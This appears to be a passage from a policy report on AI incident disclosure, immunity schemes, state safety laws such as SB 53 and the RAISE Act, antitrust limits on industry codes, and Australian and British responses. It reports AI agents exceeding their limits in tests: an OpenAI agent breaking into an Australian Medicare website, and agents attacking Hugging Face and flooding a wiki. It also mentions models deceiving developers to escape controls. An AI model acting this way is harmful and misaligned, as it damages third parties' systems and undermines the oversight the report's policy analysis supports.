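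Officials could instead reward the first company to disclose. Under rules that the US Justice Department revised in 1993, the first member of a price-fixing cartel to confess can escape prosecution. Applications rose from about one a year to more than one a month. A reward worth more than 7 would likewise lead the first company in the worked example to disclose. But cartel members hurry because each fears that another will reveal their shared secret. An AI company has less reason to hurry, since its incident may be known only to its own staff.

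Companies may find *pooled statistics* easier to accept. Each would report its number of incidents in confidence to the neutral body, which would publish only the total. Researchers could then see whether incidents were becoming more common, but not which companies had caused them. Pooling would also protect careless companies, and it would give careful ones none of the credit that might start the unravelling.

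Totals also depend on how companies count. Anthropic's three July incidents involved six test runs, and about 700 agents took part in what most people would call one attack on Hugging Face. Without a common definition, a company could reduce its count by grouping events. The small number of developers is another problem, because if six companies together report 140 incidents and one has already admitted to 80, anyone can work out that the other five had 60 between them.

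### How aviation gets people to report mistakes

In December 1974 an airliner approaching Dulles airport near Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had misunderstood the same approach instructions and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach the crew that crashed.

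The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, set up a scheme for reporting near misses, but pilots were reluctant to confess to an agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 the space agency NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, began running the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) on the FAA's behalf.

Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew send reports to NASA. Analysts read each one and sometimes call the sender for details. They remove names and other identifying details, send back a slip proving that the person filed a report, and add the anonymous account to a public database. If a report reveals an urgent hazard, they alert the people who can fix it.

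Reporting also brings limited immunity. The FAA will not fine people or suspend their licences for a violation they reported within ten days, even if it learns of the violation from another source, though it can still record the violation. The violation must have been inadvertent, and the person must have had no other violation in the past five years. The protection does not cover crimes, accidents or incompetence. ASRS now receives roughly 100,000 reports a year.

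Nobody can calculate an accident rate from ASRS reports, because people choose whether to send them. A rise in reports may mean that flying has become more dangerous or that more crews have learned about the scheme. The reports are more useful for discovering hazards, such as two airports with confusingly similar instructions.

An AI version could take reports from individual engineers as well as companies. Managers could then no longer keep an incident secret just by staying silent. If this raised the chance of exposure in the worked example from 0.2 to 0.7, the penalty needed to make disclosure worthwhile would fall from 35 to 10.

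The body that received the reports would need the trust NASA has. CAISSI has the technical knowledge, but engineers might hesitate to confide in a centre whose senior officials were reportedly moving to the White House. Anonymity would also be harder to protect. Thousands of pilots fly the same aircraft, but readers would soon trace a detailed account of agents flooding a dormant German wiki to one of a handful of developers. Pilots also have a personal reason to report, since the next accident could kill them.

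### The case against immunity

Fear of punishment gives companies a reason to prevent incidents. Suppose a safer test environment costs a company 4 and would prevent an incident that otherwise has a 50% chance of happening. If the fine for the incident is 10, the company avoids an expected loss of 5 by spending 4. If it can escape the fine by reporting the incident afterwards, building the safer environment saves it nothing. The company might still build it to protect its reputation, but the public would be relying on that motive.

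Immunity can also weaken the regulator. In March 2007, Southwest Airlines told the FAA that it had flown 46 planes without compulsory inspections for cracks. It made the report through a programme that spares airlines fines for violations they disclose themselves. An FAA supervisor accepted the report and let the planes keep flying before Southwest had inspected them all. Southwest found cracks in six. After FAA inspectors took the matter to Congress, the agency proposed a fine of $10.2 million, and the airline eventually agreed to pay $7.5 million.

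Victims could also object to immunity. A regulator may forgive a company in exchange for information, but Hugging Face's customers did not agree to give up claims for damage to their data. Immunity could cover fines and still let people sue. Companies would find this less attractive, but they could still benefit from a promise that nobody would use the report itself as evidence in court.

The conditions in ASRS answer some of these objections. A company should not qualify for immunity if it knowingly ran a dangerous test, as California accuses OpenAI of doing. It also should not qualify if it reports only after learning that a journalist has the story, or if it failed to fix the cause of a similar earlier incident. Supporters of immunity can also accept reduced fines instead. In the worked example, cutting the fine for an incident from 5 to 2.5 lowers the penalty needed to deter concealment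 from 55 to 45.

### Making reports compulsory

If every company must report, none has to volunteer to go first. Disclosure also becomes a weaker sign of trouble, because customers know the law requires it. Some state laws and the EU's AI code already require reports of certain incidents, and OpenAI (2026) published a framework in May explaining how its practices fit California's law and the EU code.

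In Australia, a duty to notify the agency within 15 days of recording the breach would have required OpenAI to report by 27 August, two weeks before it sent the email. That deadline would not have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI recorded the incident. Only a duty to monitor tests as they run, or to search the records soon afterwards, could have done that.

Compulsory reporting still depends on someone catching companies that stay silent. If the chance of exposure is 0.2, a company has reason to disclose alone only if it expects a penalty above 35 for staying silent, whether or not a law requires the report. Inspections, whistleblower protection and outside testers can raise the chance of exposure. Anthropic notes that the UK AI Security Institute itself reported an incident that occurred during its testing of a Claude model, so the company could not have kept it quiet.

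Officials must also be ready to receive the reports. Developers that run billions of tests could send hundreds of notices a month, and a serious one might sit unread among them, as OpenAI's notice did in a public inbox in Canberra. A working system would need a contact point staffed at all hours, a short standard form, and someone with the authority to tell the affected agency the same day.

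## How does the law strengthen, limit or give way to a voluntary code?

The law can hold a company to a promise it made voluntarily. Regulators and investors can sue over false claims about safety, courts can use an industry's code to judge whether a company was careless, and legislatures can order companies to follow their own rules. But competition law limits what rivals may agree on when they write a code together.

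### Promises to customers and investors

The FTC can act against "unfair or deceptive" business practices. No general federal law requires an AI company to test its models, but a company that says it tests them and does not may be deceiving its customers. The FTC must show that a claim was likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that mattered to them, but it does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone.

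The FTC's power over deceptive claims extends to claims about following a collective code. In 2012 Google paid $22.5 million after it told users of Apple's Safari browser that it would not track them for advertising and then tracked them. The FTC also alleged that Google had falsely claimed to follow an advertising group's code, which required members to disclose how they collected data.

The FTC could demand that money only because Google was already under an order about earlier privacy promises. A company that breaks a promise for the first time usually receives an order and pays a fine only if it then breaks the order, as Facebook did before paying $5 billion in 2019. The FTC subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026. If it found that either had misled consumers, it would be more likely to begin with an order than a large fine.

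The wording of a promise also affects whether a regulator can enforce it. When xAI changed commitments in its safety framework to things it "may" do, it left a regulator little to enforce. Some claims under the White House accord will be easier to check, such as a company's claim that it has hired an independent auditor. But the FTC's leaders answer to the president who endorsed the accord, and they may not want to embarrass its signatories.

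State attorneys general have similar powers and do not answer to the president. California's attorney general accuses OpenAI of misleading the public and seeks $2,500 per violation, which matches the maximum under the state's general law on unfair business practices.

Investors can sue over materially false statements too, but vague statements rarely qualify. Shareholders sued Hewlett-Packard after its chief executive resigned in 2010 for breaking the company's code of ethics. A federal appeals court rejected the case in 2017 because such a code describes how a company hopes its staff will behave, without guaranteeing that they will.

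Investors in the coal company Massey Energy did better. After an explosion killed 29 miners in 2010, they argued that Massey had misrepresented its safety record. A judge let the case proceed, and the company's new owner agreed to pay $265 million. An AI company therefore risks little by saying it is "committed to safety", but it could be sued if it says it monitors every agent and doesn't. The drawback is that lawyers may advise companies to stick to vague promises.

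### Industry custom as a test of care

In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held a tug owner liable for not having working radios on two tugs, even though most tug owners had not yet fitted radios. The tugs were towing coal barges to New York in March 1928 when a gale sank two of the barges off New Jersey. A working radio would have warned the captains in time to shelter. Judge Learned Hand wrote that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting a useful device, and that courts must have the final say on what care requires.

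In a *negligence* case, an injured person has to show that a company failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the injury. An industry's custom is evidence of what is reasonable. If an AI company skips a precaution that its competitors have written into a code, it will struggle to argue that the precaution was impractical. Following the code helps a company's defence but does not guarantee that it will win, because under *The T.J. Hooper* a court can find a whole industry's practice negligent. Suppose all six signatories of the accord tested their models' hacking skills on computers without noticing that the computers were connected to the internet. A court could still call this careless if checking the connection would have taken almost no time or money.

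Competitors therefore cannot fully protect themselves from liability by agreeing on a low standard. But courts act only after someone has been hurt, and a claimant may find it hard to prove that a better precaution existed if no company has tried one. Companies that adopt stricter rules than their rivals also take a risk, because some US courts let juries treat a breach of a company's own rules as evidence of negligence. Other courts worry that this would discourage companies from setting high standards.

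An organisation that writes a weak standard may be liable as well. William Snyder caught HIV from a blood transfusion in 1984, when the American Association of Blood Banks did not require its members to use an available indirect test. In 1996 New Jersey's highest court upheld a verdict that the association was partly responsible. A California court rejected a similar claim against the association three years later, so the founders of SAFA, the proposed AI standards body, cannot be sure how a court would treat them.

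### Conditions in government contracts

A government can write a voluntary standard into a contract, so a company that breaks the standard also breaks the contract. If a US contractor knowingly makes false claims to get paid, the False Claims Act lets the government recover three times its losses plus penalties. Employees can bring the case on the government's behalf and keep a share of the money. In 2022 the rocket-engine maker Aerojet Rocketdyne agreed to pay $9 million after a former employee accused it of misrepresenting its cybersecurity to win federal contracts.

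This gives engineers a financial reason to expose a false safety claim, which few voluntary codes do. But contract terms bind only the companies that want the government's business, and officials can waive a term when they urgently need the product.

### State laws that make companies follow their own rules

California and New York have made safety frameworks compulsory. In Senate Bill 53 (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), California's legislators found that major developers had already made such frameworks an industry best practice, but that not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses almost the same words. In both states, a voluntary practice became the basis of a law because only some companies followed it properly.

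| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| **Status** | In force since January 2026 | In force from 1 January 2027 |
| **Who has the full duties** | Developers with a model trained on more than 10²⁶ operations and annual revenue above $500 million | The same |
| **Main duty** | Publish a safety framework and follow it | The same |
| **Reporting a critical incident** | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger | Within 72 hours, or 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger |
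| **Maximum penalty** | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| **Who can sue** | The state attorney general | The state attorney general |

The governor of New York signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and its final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley.

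These laws give a company's framework legal force. Suppose the framework says an outside tester will examine each frontier model before release, but the company skips the test to meet a deadline. Before 2026, it would have faced criticism. Now California can seek a penalty for breaking the framework, according to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, and another if the company falsely claimed the test took place. Companies can still weaken a framework, but they must publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days.

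The penalties are small for companies of this size. Legislators cut California's maximum from $10 million to $1 million before passing the bill, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. New York similarly reduced its maximums of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones (Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*). The smallest company subject to the full duties has just over $500 million in annual revenue, so one maximum fine would cost it about 0.2% of that. The limit under the EU's AI Act is 3%.

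Both laws also define a critical safety incident narrowly. Three of the four kinds involve death, injury or catastrophic harm. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to escape its controls, but only if this greatly increases the risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. OpenAI's agent broke into an Australian Medicare website without hurting anyone, so a similar breach in California would probably not qualify. The people most concerned about such breaches would learn of them only if the company chose to disclose them or had promised in its own framework to report them.

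The threshold of 10²⁶ operations leaves another gap. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of frontier AI rules, noted that public estimates in May 2026 put only three models above it: Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5. Anthropic's later disclosure about how it trained its models suggests that some of the most capable ones fall outside both laws. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions every year, starting by January 2027, but they would take effect only if legislators adopted them.

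Defenders of SB 53 think it should be judged by the evidence it produces. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) warns that regulating early may lock in bad policy, while waiting may leave people exposed. SB 53 lets companies design their own safety practices but makes them show their evidence and gives the state a role in checking it. For example, large developers must regularly send California's emergency services office a confidential summary of the risks from models they use internally. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) also calls compulsory transparency the right starting point, because AI changes faster than detailed rules can.

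Illinois has since passed a similar law that also requires outside evaluation of models. Legislators had removed that requirement from the California and New York bills after opposition from industry.

### Rivals who write rules together

The Sherman Act of 1890, the main US competition law, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. When competitors write a common standard, they make an agreement that could keep a rival's product off the market.

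In the 1970s a small company called Hydrolevel sold a new device that cut off a boiler's fuel when its water ran low. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) wrote the boiler safety code, which most states had made law. An executive at Hydrolevel's main competitor was vice-chairman of the ASME committee responsible for the part of the code that covered such devices. He and the committee's chairman helped draft a letter asking ASME about devices like Hydrolevel's. The chairman then prepared the reply, which implied that the devices were unsafe, and the competitor's sales staff used it to discourage Hydrolevel's customers from buying.

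In 1982 the Supreme Court held ASME itself liable, even though it had not approved the scheme or gained from it. The Court reasoned that a standards body is in the best position to stop its volunteers from misusing its name. If SAFA lets employees of Google or OpenAI decide whether a competitor's model meets its standards, it will face the same liability risk.

*Allied Tube* (1988) began when a maker of plastic tubing for electrical wires asked the National Fire Protection Association to approve its product in a model code that many governments adopted with little change. Steel companies feared the competition, so they recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the proposal, which lost by 394 votes to 390. The steel companies argued that they had in effect been lobbying governments, which US law lets competitors do together. The Supreme Court disagreed because the vote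 took place in a private body and the voters included people with a commercial interest in the result.

Official encouragement does not make an agreement lawful either. In the 1930s, oil companies bought up surplus petrol to support prices, and argued that federal officials had known about the plan. The Supreme Court ruled in 1940 that informal approval gave them no immunity. The president's signature on the White House accord therefore does not protect its signatories if they later agree on something that harms competition.

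US law gives standards bodies some protection. A 2004 act requires courts to weigh a standard's benefits against its harm to competition, instead of condemning it automatically. A standards body that notifies the Justice Department and the FTC in time also owes only actual damages if it loses a case, instead of the usual triple damages. To qualify, a body needs open procedures, a balance of interests, an appeals process and decisions by consensus. This protection does not cover the companies that take part. A body run by three large developers might not have enough balance to qualify, so SAFA has a legal reason, as well as a political one, to give smaller companies and outsiders a real say.

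An agreement to slow AI development would carry more antitrust risk than an agreement on tests. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's rule that stopped its members from competing on price. The society said that low bids led to unsafe buildings, but the court rejected the argument that competition itself was too dangerous. A court could respond similarly to AI companies that agreed to delay their models. Each company could promise separately to stop at a certain point, but if the promises were identical and followed private talks, a court might infer an agreement. Congress could remove the doubt by exempting certain safety agreements, and companies can ask the Justice Department in advance whether it would challenge a particular plan.

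### Do codes favour large companies?

A lawful code can still favor large companies over small ones, because much of the cost of compliance does not depend on a company's size. A $5 million audit is 0.1% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $5 billion, and 10% for one that takes in $50 million. Large companies also send more people to the meetings where members write the rules.

Smaller developers made this complaint about the unpublished federal testing framework of August 2026. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) cites a source who said that only a handful of companies were involved. The framework reportedly covers closed models that have state-of-the-art abilities and present a national security risk, but the source said it does not clearly define either condition. A small company cannot prepare for a review if it does not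 know what would trigger one.

The framework appears not to cover open-weight models. Some people think this helps their developers, who can release a model without waiting up to 30 days for a government review. Others expect customers to prefer closed models that seem to have the government's approval. Both could happen, but with different customers. A start-up might choose whichever model came out first, while a bank might want one that officials had tested.

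Leaving out open-weight models also weakens the framework as a safety measure. Nolan notes that US officials worry most about open-weight models from Chinese companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot. A voluntary American review could hardly have covered those, but it could have covered open-weight models from US companies. Testing before release matters more for open-weight models than for closed ones, because developers cannot withdraw them later.

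Supporters of codes and safety laws reply that the heaviest duties can fall on the largest companies. SB 53 exempts developers with revenue below $500 million from most of its requirements, and its drafters wrote that they wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill introduced in July 2026, would also vary its requirements by developer size (Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026)).

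Such exemptions protect competition but reduce safety somewhat. When California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed an earlier, stricter bill in 2024, he warned that smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous as the large ones it covered. A government could partly resolve this conflict by paying for tests of small developers' models. But exemptions and subsidies would not help a small company that cannot read the federal framework.

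### Three ways a code can relate to a law

A code may later become law, help companies comply with a law, or take the place of a law.

| Role of the code | Example | If a company breaks the code | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model for a later law | Safety frameworks, then SB 53 | It can face a penalty once the law is in force | Legislators copy only what companies already do |
| Means of complying with a law | The EU's AI code | It must show in another way that it obeys the law | Companies influence what the law means in practice |
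| Replacement for a law | The industry-led standards in the White House's March 2026 plan | It faces bad publicity, unless it also broke another law | No binding rule exists if the code fails |

### When a code becomes law

CSIS compared six state bills with the EU code, the Seoul commitments and a proposal from Anthropic. The state bills that resembled existing industry practice became law, while the strictest ones failed. The bill that Newsom vetoed would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. None of the newer bills CSIS examined includes this requirement.

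Supporters of voluntary codes can take some credit for this. Anthropic, which had already published a framework, supported SB 53, though industry groups opposed it. But the same history suggests that a voluntary practice can limit what legislators are willing to demand. CSIS describes the most widely accepted measures as a minimum common denominator. We can't tell from these bills alone how much the existing codes limited them, because companies would have lobbied against strict bills anyway.

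A code can also gain legal force without a legislature rewriting it. Brookings cites the Basel Committee's international standards on how much capital banks must hold, which national regulators enforce, and wants something comparable for AI.

### When a code is a way to comply

In the EU, the AI Act sets broad duties, and companies can use the voluntary code to show that they meet them. California and New York have a less obvious version of this arrangement. State officials may accept a federal law, regulation or guidance document on incident reporting in place of their own rules if it is at least roughly as strict. A company that chooses this option and then breaks the federal standard also breaks state law.

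The federal standard can be voluntary. If the White House's AI task force published guidance on reporting incidents and California accepted it, any company that chose to comply by following it would be bound by it. The accord is currently too vague about incidents to serve this purpose. This option would let a company follow one set of reporting rules, and states would keep the power to punish it for breaking them.

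### When a code is offered instead of a law

In March 2026, the White House published its recommendations for a national AI law. It advised Congress not to create "any new federal rulemaking body to regulate AI", according to ANSI's *National Policy Framework for AI Highlights Industry-led Standards, Workforce Development* (2026). It recommended relying instead on industry-led standards and on existing agencies, which know their own sectors. It also wanted *federal pre-emption*, in which a national law overrides state laws.

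The administration mainly argues that many different state laws would burden companies and that slower development would help China. Companies argue similarly and, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Transparency Requirements Emerge as Congress Crafts Framework* (2026), want a single federal disclosure rule instead of separate ones in states such as California, New York and Colorado. Having several sets of rules does burden companies, as the two deadlines for reporting incidents show, although a company could meet both by following New York's shorter one.

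Congress has so far refused to override the states. In 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December, President Trump ordered the creation of a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and outlined possible limits on federal funding for states with "onerous" AI laws. A president cannot cancel a state law by executive order, so SB 53 and the RAISE Act still stand.

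In June 2026, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan published a draft federal law that would for three years override state rules on the development of AI models. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that one safety group thought the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Nobody had formally introduced the draft by early December, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026).

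The effect of pre-emption depends heavily on what replaces the state laws. A federal law with strict duties and large fines could protect people better than SB 53 does, and would protect them in every state. But if Congress overrides the states and leaves safety to voluntary standards, it removes the most credible background threat that companies face. As in the bargaining example, firms might then do less even if the code's text did not change. A three-year limit on pre-emption would let the threat return, but AI companies may make some of their riskiest decisions before then.

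States are still adding to the pressure. When California's new legislative session opened in December, lawmakers introduced AB 1, a bill that would have the state assign independent evaluators to large developers and let it order a company to suspend a model's training, use or release. Another bill, SB 27, would let the state limit the computing power a company spends on frontier AI research. Obernolte and Trahan's draft could conflict with parts of these bills. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, said the week the session opened that industry standards are "a good first step" but not enough by themselves.

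Congress may also change course. Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027, and Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects this could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight. The president could still veto a bill he thought went too far.

### Australia decides to legislate

Australia relied on voluntary guidance before 2026. It published ethics principles for AI in 2019, followed by a voluntary safety standard that it later condensed into six recommended practices. The government could not penalise a developer for ignoring any of this guidance.

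The government changed its approach after OpenAI's agent broke into the Medicare website. A rapid review called for closer scrutiny of advanced AI and stronger safeguards, and the government accepted all 18 of its recommendations. On 10 November 2026, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced that developers of the most advanced models would have six legal duties, which Mills (2026), in *AI Safety Obligations Mandated for Frontier Developers*, lists:

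- keep security controls in place while developing and using a model;
- identify and manage serious risks;
- submit models to independent evaluation;
- notify the government quickly of significant incidents;
- publish safety and security frameworks;
- update their practices as standards change.

Most of these duties resemble promises that OpenAI and its competitors already made in Seoul or at the White House, but a new regulator will be able to punish companies that breach the duties. The duty to report incidents is a direct response to OpenAI's delay in giving notice in the Medicare case.

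None of this is law yet. The Australian government expects to introduce a bill in early 2027, and it has not settled the penalties or exactly which companies the duties will cover. It has also suggested a new criminal offence for AI companies that fail to prevent harm, but has not published a draft. Australia will have to enforce its law against developers based mainly in the US. Its strongest means of doing so is restricting their access to Australian customers, whom a company might not want to lose but could do without.

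### Britain puts international principles first

On 30 November 2026, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He warned that AI might soon start improving itself without human direction. His office said Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI.

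Business Quarter, a British business publication, reported in December that Burnham wanted international principles to come before a British AI bill, which a parliamentary committee had called for in September. The danger he describes would cross borders, and a British law could do little about a model that a company trains and uses internally in California or Beijing. An agreement with the US and China could cover far more of the world's frontier development.

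But an international agreement needs the consent of governments with very different views on regulation, and the principles they all accept may be vague. While they negotiate, developers face less pressure from British law. Australia's decision suggests that a country can pass a law and keep negotiating. The UK AI Security Institute still needs developers' permission to test a model before release, and a bill could give it the right to demand access.
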